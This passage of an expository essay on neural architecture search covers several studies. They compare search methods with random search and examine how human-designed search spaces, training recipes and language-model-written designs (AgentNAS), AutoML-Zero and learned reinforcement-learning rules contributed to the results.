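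For the larger image cells, Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, which lists the accuracy of 423,624 fully trained designs. With weight sharing, the designs that ENAS chose averaged 91.8% accuracy. When they gave ENAS's controller the true accuracies from the table instead, the average rose to 93.5%. They calculated that the chance of the best result of ten ENAS runs beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90%.

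That is strong evidence against weight sharing, at least as these methods used it, but weaker evidence for the controller. The best design the controller found with true accuracies ranked 4,610th, just inside the top 1.1%. A random search of about 90 fully trained designs would be expected to do as well. A run that learns from fully trained designs should be compared with a random search that trains the same number, and ten draws are far too few for that comparison.

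### Eight methods on five sets of pictures

Comparing published NAS methods is difficult because each tends to come with its own search space and training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured each method against its own space. They took eight methods that needed less than four GPU-days per search. For each one they trained eight searched designs and eight random designs from the same space, using that method's own recipe. They reported the relative improvement,

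100 × (A_m − A_r) / A_r,

where A_m is the average accuracy of the searched designs and A_r that of the random ones. A good space or recipe raises both averages, so neither can make the search look better than it is. Besides CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they used pictures of sports, indoor scenes and flowers.

| Method | Improvement on CIFAR-10 | Average improvement on the other four sets | Sets (of five) on which it did worse than random |
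|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | −0.48% | 1.32% | 1 |
| StacNAS | 0.43% | 0.79% | 1 |
| PDARTS | 0.52% | 0.78% | 0 |
| MANAS | 0.18% | 0.58% | 1 |
| DARTS | 0.32% | 0.11% | 1 |
| ENAS | 0.01% | −0.54% | 1 |
| NAO | 0.44% | −0.93% | 4 |
| CNAS | 0.74% | −1.27% | 4 |

In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs were worse than random ones, and the average improvement across all 40 was 0.14%. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. The methods were most consistent on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight did at least slightly better than random. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because researchers had tuned most of the methods on CIFAR-10.

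Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs from the DARTS space with ten recipes to measure the effect of training. The recipes ranged from 600 epochs with no extras to 1,500 epochs on wider networks with masked and distorted images and other additions. Changing the recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the most elaborate recipe, the best of the eight designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

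They also trained 32 random designs twice, changing only the seed. A design's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order. Changing the number of stacked cells had a similar effect on the ranking, and some designs moved up to 18 places. This matters because DARTS searches with 8 cells and then builds the final network with 20.

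All three audits covered methods that need little compute, most of which used weight sharing, in a small family of search spaces. They don't show that the compute-heavy Google searches of 2016 to 2018 did no better than random sampling. Real and colleagues' own tests had already found that AmoebaNet's evolutionary search beat random search by about half a point.

### Why random search does well in a narrow space

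How well random search does depends on how much the designs in a space differ in accuracy. If the accuracies follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that all of n random draws fall below μ + xσ is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the same function as in Fisher's model. On average, the best of 100 draws therefore lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This distance grows very slowly with n, as the table shows for two invented spaces, one narrow and one varied.

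| Random designs tried | Best draw, in standard deviations above the mean | Narrow space (mean 97%, σ = 0.2 points) | Varied space (mean 80%, σ = 4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 97.8% | 95.4% |

A search strategy that needed only 100 designs to match a random search of 10,000 would beat a random search of 100 by 5.4 points in the varied space. In the narrow space it would gain less than 0.3 points, about twice the average difference between two training runs of the same design, so an excellent strategy would be hard to tell from a useless one there.

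Accuracy varies about as little in the DARTS space as in the invented one. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random DARTS designs and found a mean accuracy of 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If accuracy followed a bell curve, the best of 214 would be expected to reach about 97.7%. The actual best was 97.56%, so there is even less room to improve on the average design than there would be under a bell curve. The worst, at 96.18%, was much further from the mean.

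Some of that spread is also luck. If two runs of one design differ by 0.13 points on average, training noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 designs. A random search that picks the highest score is partly selecting a lucky run, and the winner should lose about a quarter of its lead over the mean when retrained. Other search strategies have the same problem.

### What random search misses on NAS-Bench-101

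A completely mapped space allows a better test, because the best possible result is known. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) mapped one in *NAS-Bench-101*, using more than 100 years of processor time on Google's own chips. Their cells have at most seven nodes, including the input and the output, and at most nine connections. Each node between the input and the output holds a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. After removing duplicates, Ying and colleagues trained every remaining cell on CIFAR-10 three times at full length, as well as in shorter runs.

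Most of the cells exceeded 90% accuracy, and the best averaged 94.32%. Cells modelled on two well-known human designs, ResNet and Inception, reached 93.12% and 92.95% under the same training. A search of this space could therefore find a more accurate cell than either, even with only three standard operations.

Evolution outperformed random search in two comparisons. Ying and colleagues simulated 500 runs of each strategy by looking up results in their table. The ageing evolution behind AmoebaNet overtook random search after about 25 designs, reached random search's final accuracy in about a fifth of the time, and then continued to improve. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 2,000 trained designs per run. Random search averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test images and evolution averaged 93.97%.

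To set an upper limit, they simulated a researcher who trains every cell once and picks the one with the highest score on the held-back pictures. That pick averaged 94.18% on the test pictures, short of 94.32% because even a complete search has to choose by noisy scores. Random search scored about half a point below the exhaustive pick, which makes about 8% fewer mistakes than the random one. Evolution closed about 60% of that gap.

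Wen and colleagues closed nearly all of the gap with a method that begins with random sampling. They trained 172 random cells and used the results to fit a small network that predicts a cell's accuracy from its operations and connections. They then used this network to rank a large number of untrained cells and trained only the most promising. After they had trained about 1,000 cells in all, the result was about as good as the exhaustive pick. The accuracies of a few hundred random designs are therefore enough to predict where the good ones are, but random search doesn't use them. The method also clearly beat random search on ImageNet, in a space of about 7 × 10¹⁷ networks small enough for phones.

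The bell-curve calculation does not work for NAS-Bench-101. Yu and colleagues report that its architectures average 90.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the calculation would put the best of 100 draws above 100%. Most of the spread comes from cells that train badly, including some that contain only pooling. Random search easily avoids these, so the wide spread gives other strategies less of an advantage than it seems to.

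### Local search and smooth spaces

Local search is almost as simple as random search. One version starts from a random design, trains every design that differs from it by one change, moves to the best of these and repeats. When no single change helps, it starts again from another random design. This method cannot make several coordinated changes at once, so its success depends on whether improvements made one change at a time lead to good designs.

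Search methods usually beat random search on the standard benchmarks. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a revised version of the local-search paper mentioned earlier, found that local search outperformed many of the best NAS algorithms on three popular benchmarks. A second team independently reached a similar result in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), which tested a version that has no settings to tune and changes one variable at a time. The task was to find networks that are accurate and need little computation to run. This version beat random search clearly and consistently, and it performed about as well as leading evolutionary algorithms over thousands of designs.

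Ying and colleagues had measured the smoothness of the search space, which helps explain such results. They counted the distance between two cells in edits, where one edit changes an operation or adds or removes a connection. Cells a few edits apart tended to have similar accuracy, and this similarity faded out at about six edits. A randomly drawn cell has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the very best, but 35% of the space lies within six edits of one. Searching this space is close to opening Simon's faulty safe, in which each dial clicks when it is set correctly.

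Local search can still get stuck on a design that no single change improves. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* found that such traps become more common as training gets noisier. At least some of them are therefore measurement errors, where a lucky score makes a mediocre design look better than all its neighbours. More careful training would remove these. Other traps occur because some parts help only in combination, but these seem to be uncommon or easy to escape by restarting.

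In these search spaces, a program can reach nearly the best designs by making one change at a time. A program that could change several parts together would have little opportunity to show it, so results from these spaces are weak evidence about whether machines can make large design jumps.

### Random search in larger spaces

In their survey of the field, White and colleagues write that random search is strong in highly engineered search spaces where a large share of the designs are good, but performs poorly in large, diverse ones. They still recommend it as a baseline, along with random sampling and local search. Benchmarks have also expanded beyond small images. NAS-Bench-360, which the survey lists, covers ten problems, including protein folding and the control of artificial limbs.

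White and colleagues also give the rule that the best of k random designs falls, on average, in about the top 100/k percent of the space. For 2,000 random samples that is the top 0.05%, whether the space holds thousands of designs or 10²⁰. A larger space is harder for random search only if its best designs are much better than the rest of that top 0.05%, which is probably not the case in the DARTS space. In a space of whole programs, perhaps one in a billion does anything useful, so nearly all of the top 0.05% is worthless and a random search of 2,000 programs would almost certainly find nothing useful.

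## How much of the result people had built into the search space

Random search does well in a space where most designs are good, and people had built these spaces to be that way. White and colleagues point out that researchers modelled most of the popular spaces on the best human designs of the time. The cells of NAS-Bench-101, for example, resemble ResNet and Inception. The 2019 audits compared strategies within fixed spaces, so they could not measure how much the human design of those spaces contributed. Other researchers varied the space and kept the strategy simple.

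### Randomly wired networks

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, left a network's connections to chance. They used three textbook recipes for random graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by connections:

- Erdős–Rényi joins each pair of nodes with probability P.
- Barabási–Albert adds nodes one at a time and joins each to M existing nodes, favouring those that already have many connections.
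- Watts–Strogatz places the nodes in a ring, joins each to its K nearest neighbours, then redirects each connection to a random node with probability P.

To turn a 32-node graph into one stage of a network, the program gives every connection a direction, so that data cannot flow in a loop. Each node adds its inputs together in learned proportions, sets negative numbers to zero, applies a 3×3 convolution, rescales the result and sends a copy along every outgoing connection. One extra node feeds data in at the start, and another averages the results at the end. The full network chains several stages, each with a smaller image than the one before and twice as many channels (parallel sets of features), a layout that people had borrowed from ResNet. Nearly all the computation happens inside the nodes, so the wiring changes the total amount of computation by only about 2%.

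Three randomly wired networks built by Xie and colleagues scored 79.0% to 79.1% on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 scored 77.1% with similar compute. Five random networks averaged 79.0%, so these three were not lucky picks. Among networks small enough for phones, the random ones averaged 74.7%, between NASNet-A at 74.0% and the best AmoebaNet at 75.7%. Part of the lead over ResNet-50 came from things other than the wiring, because the random networks also had about 25% more weights, a different kind of convolution and extra measures against overfitting.

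Wiring can matter a great deal, but most wirings from a good recipe are about equally good. Networks from one recipe typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points (one standard deviation), not much more than the 0.1 to 0.2 points between repeated training runs of the same ResNet-50. The differences between recipes were larger. Among phone-sized networks, the best setting of Watts–Strogatz averaged 73.8% and the worst of Barabási–Albert 70.7%. A Watts–Strogatz ring with as many connections as the best setting, but none of them redirected, scored only 68.8%. These comparisons support the view that networks from one recipe score alike because the people who wrote the generator had already done the designing, rather than because wiring hardly matters.

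Xie and colleagues tried 25 settings of the three recipes before choosing one, and that choice mattered more than any random draw. They saw the same human influence in NASNet, where human rules had fixed the size of the cells and the number of inputs to each block. They concluded that people had moved from designing networks to designing the generators that produce them, and that nobody had yet automated machine learning.

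### RegNet and the deliberate narrowing of a space

In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues studied the search space itself. They began with networks of four stages, each built from copies of a standard human-designed block. Each stage had its own number of blocks (16 options), width (128 options), bottleneck ratio (3 options), which sets how far the block narrows the data inside it, and group width (6 options), which sets how many channels a convolution handles together. That gives (16 × 128 × 3 × 6)⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, possible designs.

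To judge a version of the space, they drew 500 networks from it, trained each for ten epochs on ImageNet and calculated

F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / 500

for every error level e. If one version has a higher F than another at every e, it has more good networks by any standard. Comparing whole populations is safer than comparing the single best network from each, which may just have had a lucky run. It was also cheap: 500 of these short runs cost about as much as training five ResNet-50s in full.

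They then added one restriction at a time.

| Restriction added | Designs left | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | Almost none |
| Same group width in every stage | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | Almost none |
| No stage narrower than the one before | 1.3 × 10¹³ | Much better |
| No stage with fewer blocks than the one before | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | Better |
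| Widths follow a straight line | 3.0 × 10⁸ | Better on average, best networks unchanged |

The last restriction came from a plot of the 20 best networks, in which block widths grew roughly along a straight line. The rule sets a target width for block j of

u_j = w₀ + w_a · j,

then rounds it to the nearest of w₀, w₀w_m, w₀w_m² and so on, measuring distance by ratio. With w₀ = w_a = 48 and w_m = 2, the targets are 48, 96, 144, 192, 240 and so on. Rounding gives an 11-block network with one block of width 48, one of 96, three of 192 and six of 384. A few numbers now determine all the widths and depths. Radosavovic and colleagues called the networks that follow this rule RegNets.

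In the RegNet space, a random search of about 32 networks is likely to find a good one. If "likely" means a 95% chance, roughly one RegNet in 11 is good. People had removed more than 99.9999999% of the original designs, and since the best networks were no better than before, the narrowing had helped by removing bad ones. With about the same amount of computation as ResNet-50 and identical training, the best of 25 random RegNets reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for ResNet-50. Under plain training, RegNets also beat the larger EfficientNets, though the smallest EfficientNets stayed ahead. A RegNet reached 79.9%, compared with 78.5% for EfficientNet-B5, and ran more than four times as fast. Plain training probably put EfficientNet at a disadvantage, because B5 had scored 83.3% with its original, longer recipe.

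The straight-line rule is close to a new design principle, and it held for larger networks, longer training and other kinds of block. The population study also found, contrary to common practice, that the best networks had about 20 blocks at every size and that enlarging the input images, as Tan and Le's scaling rule does, made RegNets worse. A computer trained the thousands of sampled networks, and people studied the plots and wrote the rules.

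### Grammars that can spell out any network

RegNet's designers could narrow their space because they already knew that its blocks worked. A search for something unfamiliar needs a wider space. *Towards Discovering Neural Architectures from Scratch* treats architectures as algebraic expressions, which makes it possible to describe search spaces hundreds of orders of magnitude larger than the common ones. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *einspace* because they found the results of NAS "fairly prosaic". Searches had not, for example, moved the field from convolutions to transformers.

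Their space, also called einspace, is a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols. The main rule gives four ways to expand a module, M:

M → M M | B M A | P M R | C

A module can become two modules in a row. It can split the data into branches (B), run each through a module and merge them (A). It can rearrange the data (P), run a module and rearrange it again (R). Or it can become a single computation (C), such as a linear layer, which multiplies the data by a table of weights. The program begins with one symbol and applies rules at random until only operations are left, skipping any rule whose output would have the wrong shape. Each module has a 32% chance of becoming a single computation. If that chance were below about 31%, an expansion might never end.

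Convolution has to be built in this grammar from three steps: cut the picture into patches, apply a linear layer, and put the patches back. Attention takes a few more steps. The network copies the data, passes the copies through linear layers, multiplies two of them together, turns the products into proportions, and uses these to mix a third copy. The space therefore contains both ResNets and transformers. People still made some of the design choices, including a fixed output layer and a rule that makes groups of four or eight branches identical, which suits the parallel attention units of a transformer.

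Each mutation in einspace's evolutionary search regenerates everything below a random point in a design's derivation. One mutation can therefore replace a large part of a network, whereas AmoebaNet's mutations make single edits. But the replacement is random, and large random changes rarely succeed in Fisher's model.

Ericsson and colleagues tested the space on eight unusual classification problems, such as telling which language a word comes from or predicting the result of a chess game.

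| Method | Designs tried | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in einspace | | 26.3% |
| Random search in einspace | 1,000 | 59.8% |
| Evolution in einspace from scratch | 1,000 | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18, no search | | 72.6% |
| Evolution in einspace from four human designs | 500 | 77.6% |
| Evolution in einspace from ResNet-18 | 500 | 78.2% |
| Random search in the DARTS space | | 80.4% |

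Starting from scratch, evolution ended 9 points below a standard ResNet-18. Starting from ResNet-18 instead raised its score by 14.5 points with half as many trials, and improved on ResNet-18 for all eight problems. Evolution beat random search on average, but it was far ahead on only two problems and slightly ahead on a third, while it tied on one and lost on four. In an older grammar-based space limited to convolutional networks, evolution from scratch averaged 74.7%.

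Random search in the narrow DARTS space had the highest average in the table, mostly because of one problem made of tiled CIFAR-10 pictures. It scored 91% on that problem, while the search that started from ResNet-18 in the wide space scored 61%. Without that problem, the search from ResNet-18 has the higher average, 80.7% against 78.9%, with its largest gains on written words and on identifying authors. The wide space helped on problems that people did not have in mind when they wrote the narrow one, but only when the search started from a human design.

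### Language models from scratch

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers adapted the grammar to sequences such as text in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026). The team had to stop networks from looking ahead at the symbol they were supposed to predict, so it made the program track which numbers contained information about the future and hide those numbers. Early versions had bugs, and evolution produced networks that exploited every one of them.

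Each search tried 1,000 designs. On a set of small artificial tests of memory and copying, three searches from scratch produced networks that averaged 83.9%, 65.9% and 65.5%. A transformer averaged 87.9%, and Mamba, a human-designed network that carries a running memory along the sequence, averaged 84.2%. The next table gives perplexities on two text collections.

| Text | GPT-2-style transformer | Mamba | Search from scratch | Search from the transformer |
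|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | 6.14 | 5.89 | 6.11 | 5.66 |
| Simple children's stories | 9.00 | 9.95 | 18.36 | 9.12 |

The search from scratch matched the transformer on Shakespeare but failed badly on the stories, which need a larger model and longer training. The warm start helped on Shakespeare but not on the stories.

Every network that these searches found used some variant of attention to pass information between positions. A program can therefore assemble the field's most important recent idea from smaller parts if its search space is wide enough, which those of NASNet and DARTS were not. This is weak evidence of independent discovery, though, because the grammar's only operations for moving information along a sequence were convolutions and attention-like operations. Woehrle and colleagues already knew that attention worked well when they chose the operations, and they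 added one partly to make attention-like behaviour easier to build.

### Why a wide space is harder to search

If a share p of the designs in a space is good, random search needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each design choice added to a space multiplies the number of designs, but most of the added designs don't work, and p falls. In einspace, a wide space, 1,000 random draws usually failed to find anything as good as ResNet-18. Restricting the space raises p and makes searching easier, but it may also exclude unfamiliar designs and so make discovery less likely.

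A warm start eases this trade-off. The search space stays wide, but the search begins with a design in a region where good designs are much more common. However, it may never get far from that starting design. A search strategy that favors sensible combinations could also help, and language models can partly identify them.

### AgentNAS: a language model writes the space

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, handed both the starting design and the search space to a language model. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

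1. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inspects the data and proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with its own training recipe. The system trains them briefly and reports the scores, and the model uses these to plan the next batch. After at most 160 trials, the best design becomes the seed.
2. The model cuts the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. That allows up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, roughly as many as in the DARTS space.
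3. The ageing evolution behind AmoebaNet searches these combinations for up to 160 more trials, changing one or two slots at a time.

Here too, a wider search space was harder to search. Making a slot for every operation would have allowed up to 10⁹⁰ combinations. When the model divided two of the seeds too finely, evolution could not improve on them, but it succeeded once the slots held whole modules.

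Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 problems, including gesture recognition from muscle signals, protein structure and cosmic-ray marks in telescope images. It beat the best published result on 11, and the seed alone did so on 10. A run cost $58 on average, including $13 for the language model. Most results come from a single run. When they ran six problems ten times each, evolution improved significantly on the seed in three and made the average slightly worse in the other three.

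They also ran the second and third phases from an ordinary human-designed network, to separate the effect of the starting network from the effect of the search space. The table shows error rates in per cent for the five problems where they could do this.

| Problem | Human network | einspace search from it (500 trials) | AgentNAS slots around it (160 trials) | Model's own seed (160 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
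| Pictures projected onto a sphere | 71.65 | 66.37 | 53.51 | 45.08 |
| Tiled pictures | 52.87 | 39.35 | 21.99 | 11.20 |
| Chess results | 40.65 | 39.69 | 40.19 | 33.84 |
| Language of a word | 7.40 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| Hand gestures | 7.13 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.35 |

The model's own seed was the best of the four on every problem except hand gestures. Its slots also made a better search space than einspace for the two kinds of images, with a third as many trials. The search strategy made little difference, as in the human-written spaces of 2019. Random search and evolution each did better on three of the six problems.

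Training recipes account for more of AgentNAS's gains than Jeong and colleagues suggest when they attribute the gains mainly to the architectures. AgentNAS beat einspace by 28 points on the sphere pictures, but 20 of those disappeared when its final network used einspace's recipe. On the tiled pictures, 10 of 29 points disappeared. Tuning only the recipe of the model's first design also helped on all six problems, though on five of them it helped much less than changing the architecture as well. Better recipes and better architectures each helped alone, so none of these gains required a coordinated jump.

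With AgentNAS, nobody has to write a search space for each new problem, but most of the human contribution has moved into the language model's training data. Jeong and colleagues sorted 41 of the seed networks into families, and all 41 fitted known kinds, such as ResNets, transformers and recurrent networks. For a fluid-flow problem, three Claude models all proposed Fourier neural operators, which people had invented for equations of that type. People also wrote the prompts, in which they suggested particular kinds of module for sound and other signals.

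The model did more than recall published answers, however. On seven of the problems, it was given only the data and their format, without the name or description, and it identified the subject of just one. On the word problem, its first working design had an error of 0.32%, against 2.08% for the best published result, so its prior knowledge was enough to beat that result. On the sphere and tiled pictures, its first designs were worse than the ordinary human-designed networks, and it overtook them only during a search of up to 160 trials, with feedback after each batch. Revealing the subject did not always help. When Jeong and colleagues disclosed what the chess data were, the model explored less and its final error rose from 31.4% to 35.3%.

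## Searching for learning algorithms from elementary operations

AgentNAS drew on most of what people have published about network design. Six years earlier, in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google team had taken as much human design out of a search as it could. Architecture searches start with ready-made layers and train every candidate by gradient descent, both of which people invented. The *AutoML-Zero* search was given neither, so it had to build both the model and its training procedure from simple mathematical operations.

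### Programs made of school mathematics

Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the memory. Predict turns an example's features into a guess. Learn then receives the correct label and changes the memory. To score a program, the system alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on held-out examples.

The memory consists of numbered slots for single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). Every slot starts at zero and keeps its contents from one function to the next, so Predict can use weights that Learn stored. Each instruction specifies an operation, its input slots and its output slot, for example "multiply vector 3 by number 2 and store the result in vector 5". The 65 operations cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors, matrices, averages and random numbers. Real and colleagues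 chose them by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. They left out derivatives, so the search had to evolve any gradient computation from the other operations.

The main searches began with empty programs and used AmoebaNet's ageing evolution. A mutation inserts or removes one instruction, changes one slot or constant, or replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones. The last kind changes many parts at once, but without regard to whether the changes will help.

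The proxy tasks were to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, after a random matrix had reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Some processes used handwritten digits instead. These tasks were small enough for one processor core to score 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main searches each ran on 10,000 cores for five days. At the quoted speed, each would have scored about 10¹³ programs, compared with 20,000 networks in an AmoebaNet run.

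### An evolved neural network

In an easier first experiment, the labels came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. With only one teacher, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the program as constants. With up to 100 teachers no fixed constants could work, and evolution produced a program that learns the weights. Here it is in condensed form, with names in place of slot numbers:

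```
Setup
    W = random matrix;  u = random vector;  rate = 4.1
Predict (features x)
    h = W · x
    guess = u · max(0, h)
Learn (correct label y)
    step = rate × (y − guess)
    d = step wherever h > 0, and 0 elsewhere
    W = W + outer(d × u, x)
    u = u + d
```

The term outer(a, b) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. The line that updates W is exact gradient descent for the first layer, the calculation known as backpropagation. The last line only approximates gradient descent, which would add step × max(0, h) to u and so change the entries for the most active units most. The evolved program instead adds the same amount for every active unit.

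Real and colleagues limited this search to the operations that such a network needs, and they fixed the number of lines at three for Predict and nine for Learn, which they knew to be enough. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can find backpropagation when the necessary operations and a sufficient number of lines are already known.

### Evolution against random search

Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by running long random searches on simple problems and counting the programs that beat a hand-written reference. For linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the features, about one random program in 10 million beat the reference. On other simple problems, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². These searches used fixed program lengths and only the necessary operations, so good programs must be rarer in the full space.

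On linear regression, evolution found good programs five times as often as random search for the same number of programs tried. This advantage grew as good programs became rarer. When a neural network generated the labels, random search found no good programs.

The 2019 audits of architecture search found almost no gap between search methods and random search because most designs in the spaces they examined were good. In AutoML-Zero, the average program is worthless. Where only one program in a trillion is good, random search needs about three trillion draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

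Evolution can do better if each correct line raises the score, like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe. For a solution of four lines, each with a 1 in 60 chance of coming up, it would then need about 240 tries instead of 13 million. Evolution's fivefold advantage on linear regression is far smaller than that. With 10,000 programs per run, it means that only about one run in 200 succeeded, so single lines probably brought little or no gain by themselves. (The count somewhat understates evolution, since Real and colleagues credited each run with at most one success.)

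### From an empty program to a better classifier

For the image tasks, Real and colleagues dropped the fixed lengths and allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. In 13 of their 20 searches, the best program beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. They then moved the best program overall to full-size images and retuned its constants, and they gave two human designs the same total computation for tuning. The table shows accuracy on two-class problems, where guessing would score about 50%.

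| Pictures | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Shrunken ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The evolved program beat the baselines on all four, but the baselines were weak. Random designs from the DARTS search space classify images into all ten CIFAR-10 classes with 97% accuracy. AutoML-Zero could not have matched that accuracy because its programs could not express a convolution.

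More computation made the search much more likely to succeed. In a simplified version, no run on 10 cores beat the plain neural network, while 10% of runs on 100 cores and 53% of runs on 1,000 cores did.

Four features of the winning program contributed to its accuracy. Real and colleagues measured each contribution by removing the feature, retuning the constants and recording the drop in accuracy.

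| Feature | What it does | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated weights | Predicts with the sum of all the weight matrices from training | 4.11 |
| Bilinear model | Multiplies pairs of input numbers together | 1.46 |
| Normalised gradient | Gives every gradient the same length | 1.20 |
| Noisy input | Adds and subtracts random numbers | 0.16 |

Dependencies between such features partly determine the order in which they can start to help. A training rule is useless until the program has weights that affect its predictions, and the program can't normalise a gradient until it computes one.

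### Steps that helped alone and steps that did not

Real and colleagues also added the four features to simpler programs. All four improved those programs too, so none of them needed the full combination to be useful. Hardly any architecture search had tested the parts of its best designs this way.

A single feature can still need several lines, and accumulated weights are the clearest case. One line in Learn adds the current weights to a running total, and a line at the end of Predict replaces the current weights with that total. During training, Learn puts the ordinary weights back each time, so only the final predictions use the total. Adding the Predict line first would fill the weights with zeros and ruin those predictions, while adding the Learn line first would change nothing, since no other line would use the total yet. Evolution can therefore reach this feature through a harmless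 step followed by a helpful one, although the paper does not trace the route it took.

A search that accepts only improvements would reject the harmless step. Real and colleagues designed AutoML-Zero to keep programs that behave identically, because such programs may respond differently to later mutations. Evolution can therefore reach, one change at a time, some programs that seem to require two simultaneous changes. Keeping these programs would not have helped with the earlier example of three settings, where each correct value lowers the score until all three are in place. None of the published programs clearly shows that pattern.

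Other discoveries took very little code. Real and colleagues ran further searches starting from the evolved neural network, a warm start like the one that later produced the Lion optimiser. When training had to be short, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. One program does this with a single line that repeatedly replaces the rate with its own arctangent, so 0.37 becomes 0.354, then 0.341. Shrinking the learning rate is a real design principle, and the search reached it through a small change to an existing program.

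Nearly everything on this list was already in textbooks or papers. eeNews Europe's *evolving machine learning algorithms from scratch* quotes the researchers as saying, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The best candidate for a new technique came from the searches with ten classes, where 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues could not explain why that helped.

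People had also shaped the search more than the name AutoML-Zero suggests. The division into Setup, Predict and Learn comes from ordinary machine learning. Two of the permitted operations, taking the larger of two numbers and testing whether a number is positive, are the ones used to compute a standard neural-network unit and its gradient. Moving programs to larger pictures also took manual work. Some computed their learning rate from a quantity that happened to be the right size on the small tasks, and they failed on larger ones until a person found the line and replaced it with a constant.

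### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

If a learning rule is itself a neural network, a search can adjust it by gradient descent, as DARTS did with architectures. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a search could find alternatives to the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger attempt.

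In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a game-playing network learns from rewards, and an update rule determines how its experience changes its weights. DQN, a well-known human-designed rule, trains the agent to predict future reward. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the agent's own prediction for the next moment. Oh and colleagues replaced such rules with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's weights then shift to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can determine what the agent learns to predict.

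The meta-network starts with random weights, η. One training step changes an agent's weights from θ to θ′, and how they change depends on η:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, η)

Here L measures the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, the gradient is with respect to θ, and α is the step size. If J is the reward that the updated agent earns, the chain rule gives the effect of changing η:

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ′) × (∂θ′/∂η)

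Suppose slightly raising one weight in the meta-network makes the agent jump more often, and jumping earns more reward. The formula then gives that weight a positive gradient, and the system raises it. The real calculation follows the effect through several agent updates and combines results from many agents in different games. This method can trace how the rule's outputs changed the agent, whereas Zoph and Le's controller learned only from a final score.

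*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small independent rerun of the method, reports that each agent in the original trained for 20 to 200 million steps before a fresh one replaced it. It also reports that producing the final rule, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's own chips.

Oh and colleagues first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player gets 1. Disco57 had trained on those same games, although people had also tuned their own rules on Atari for years. Results on unseen games are better evidence, and Disco57 did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, whose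 training also included ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks, was stronger still. Oh and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks, their rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods.

The untrained meta-network is a single random sample from this search space. In Gaspard's rerun, agents that learned from it did no better than random play on the generated games.

The search found some things that people had not built in. Oh and colleagues found that the open-ended predictions had come to carry information about large rewards ahead and about how random the agent's future choices would be. But people had designed the meta-network, its inputs and the games, and had set reward as the goal. The agent also kept a conventional estimate of future reward, trained towards the standard kind of target.

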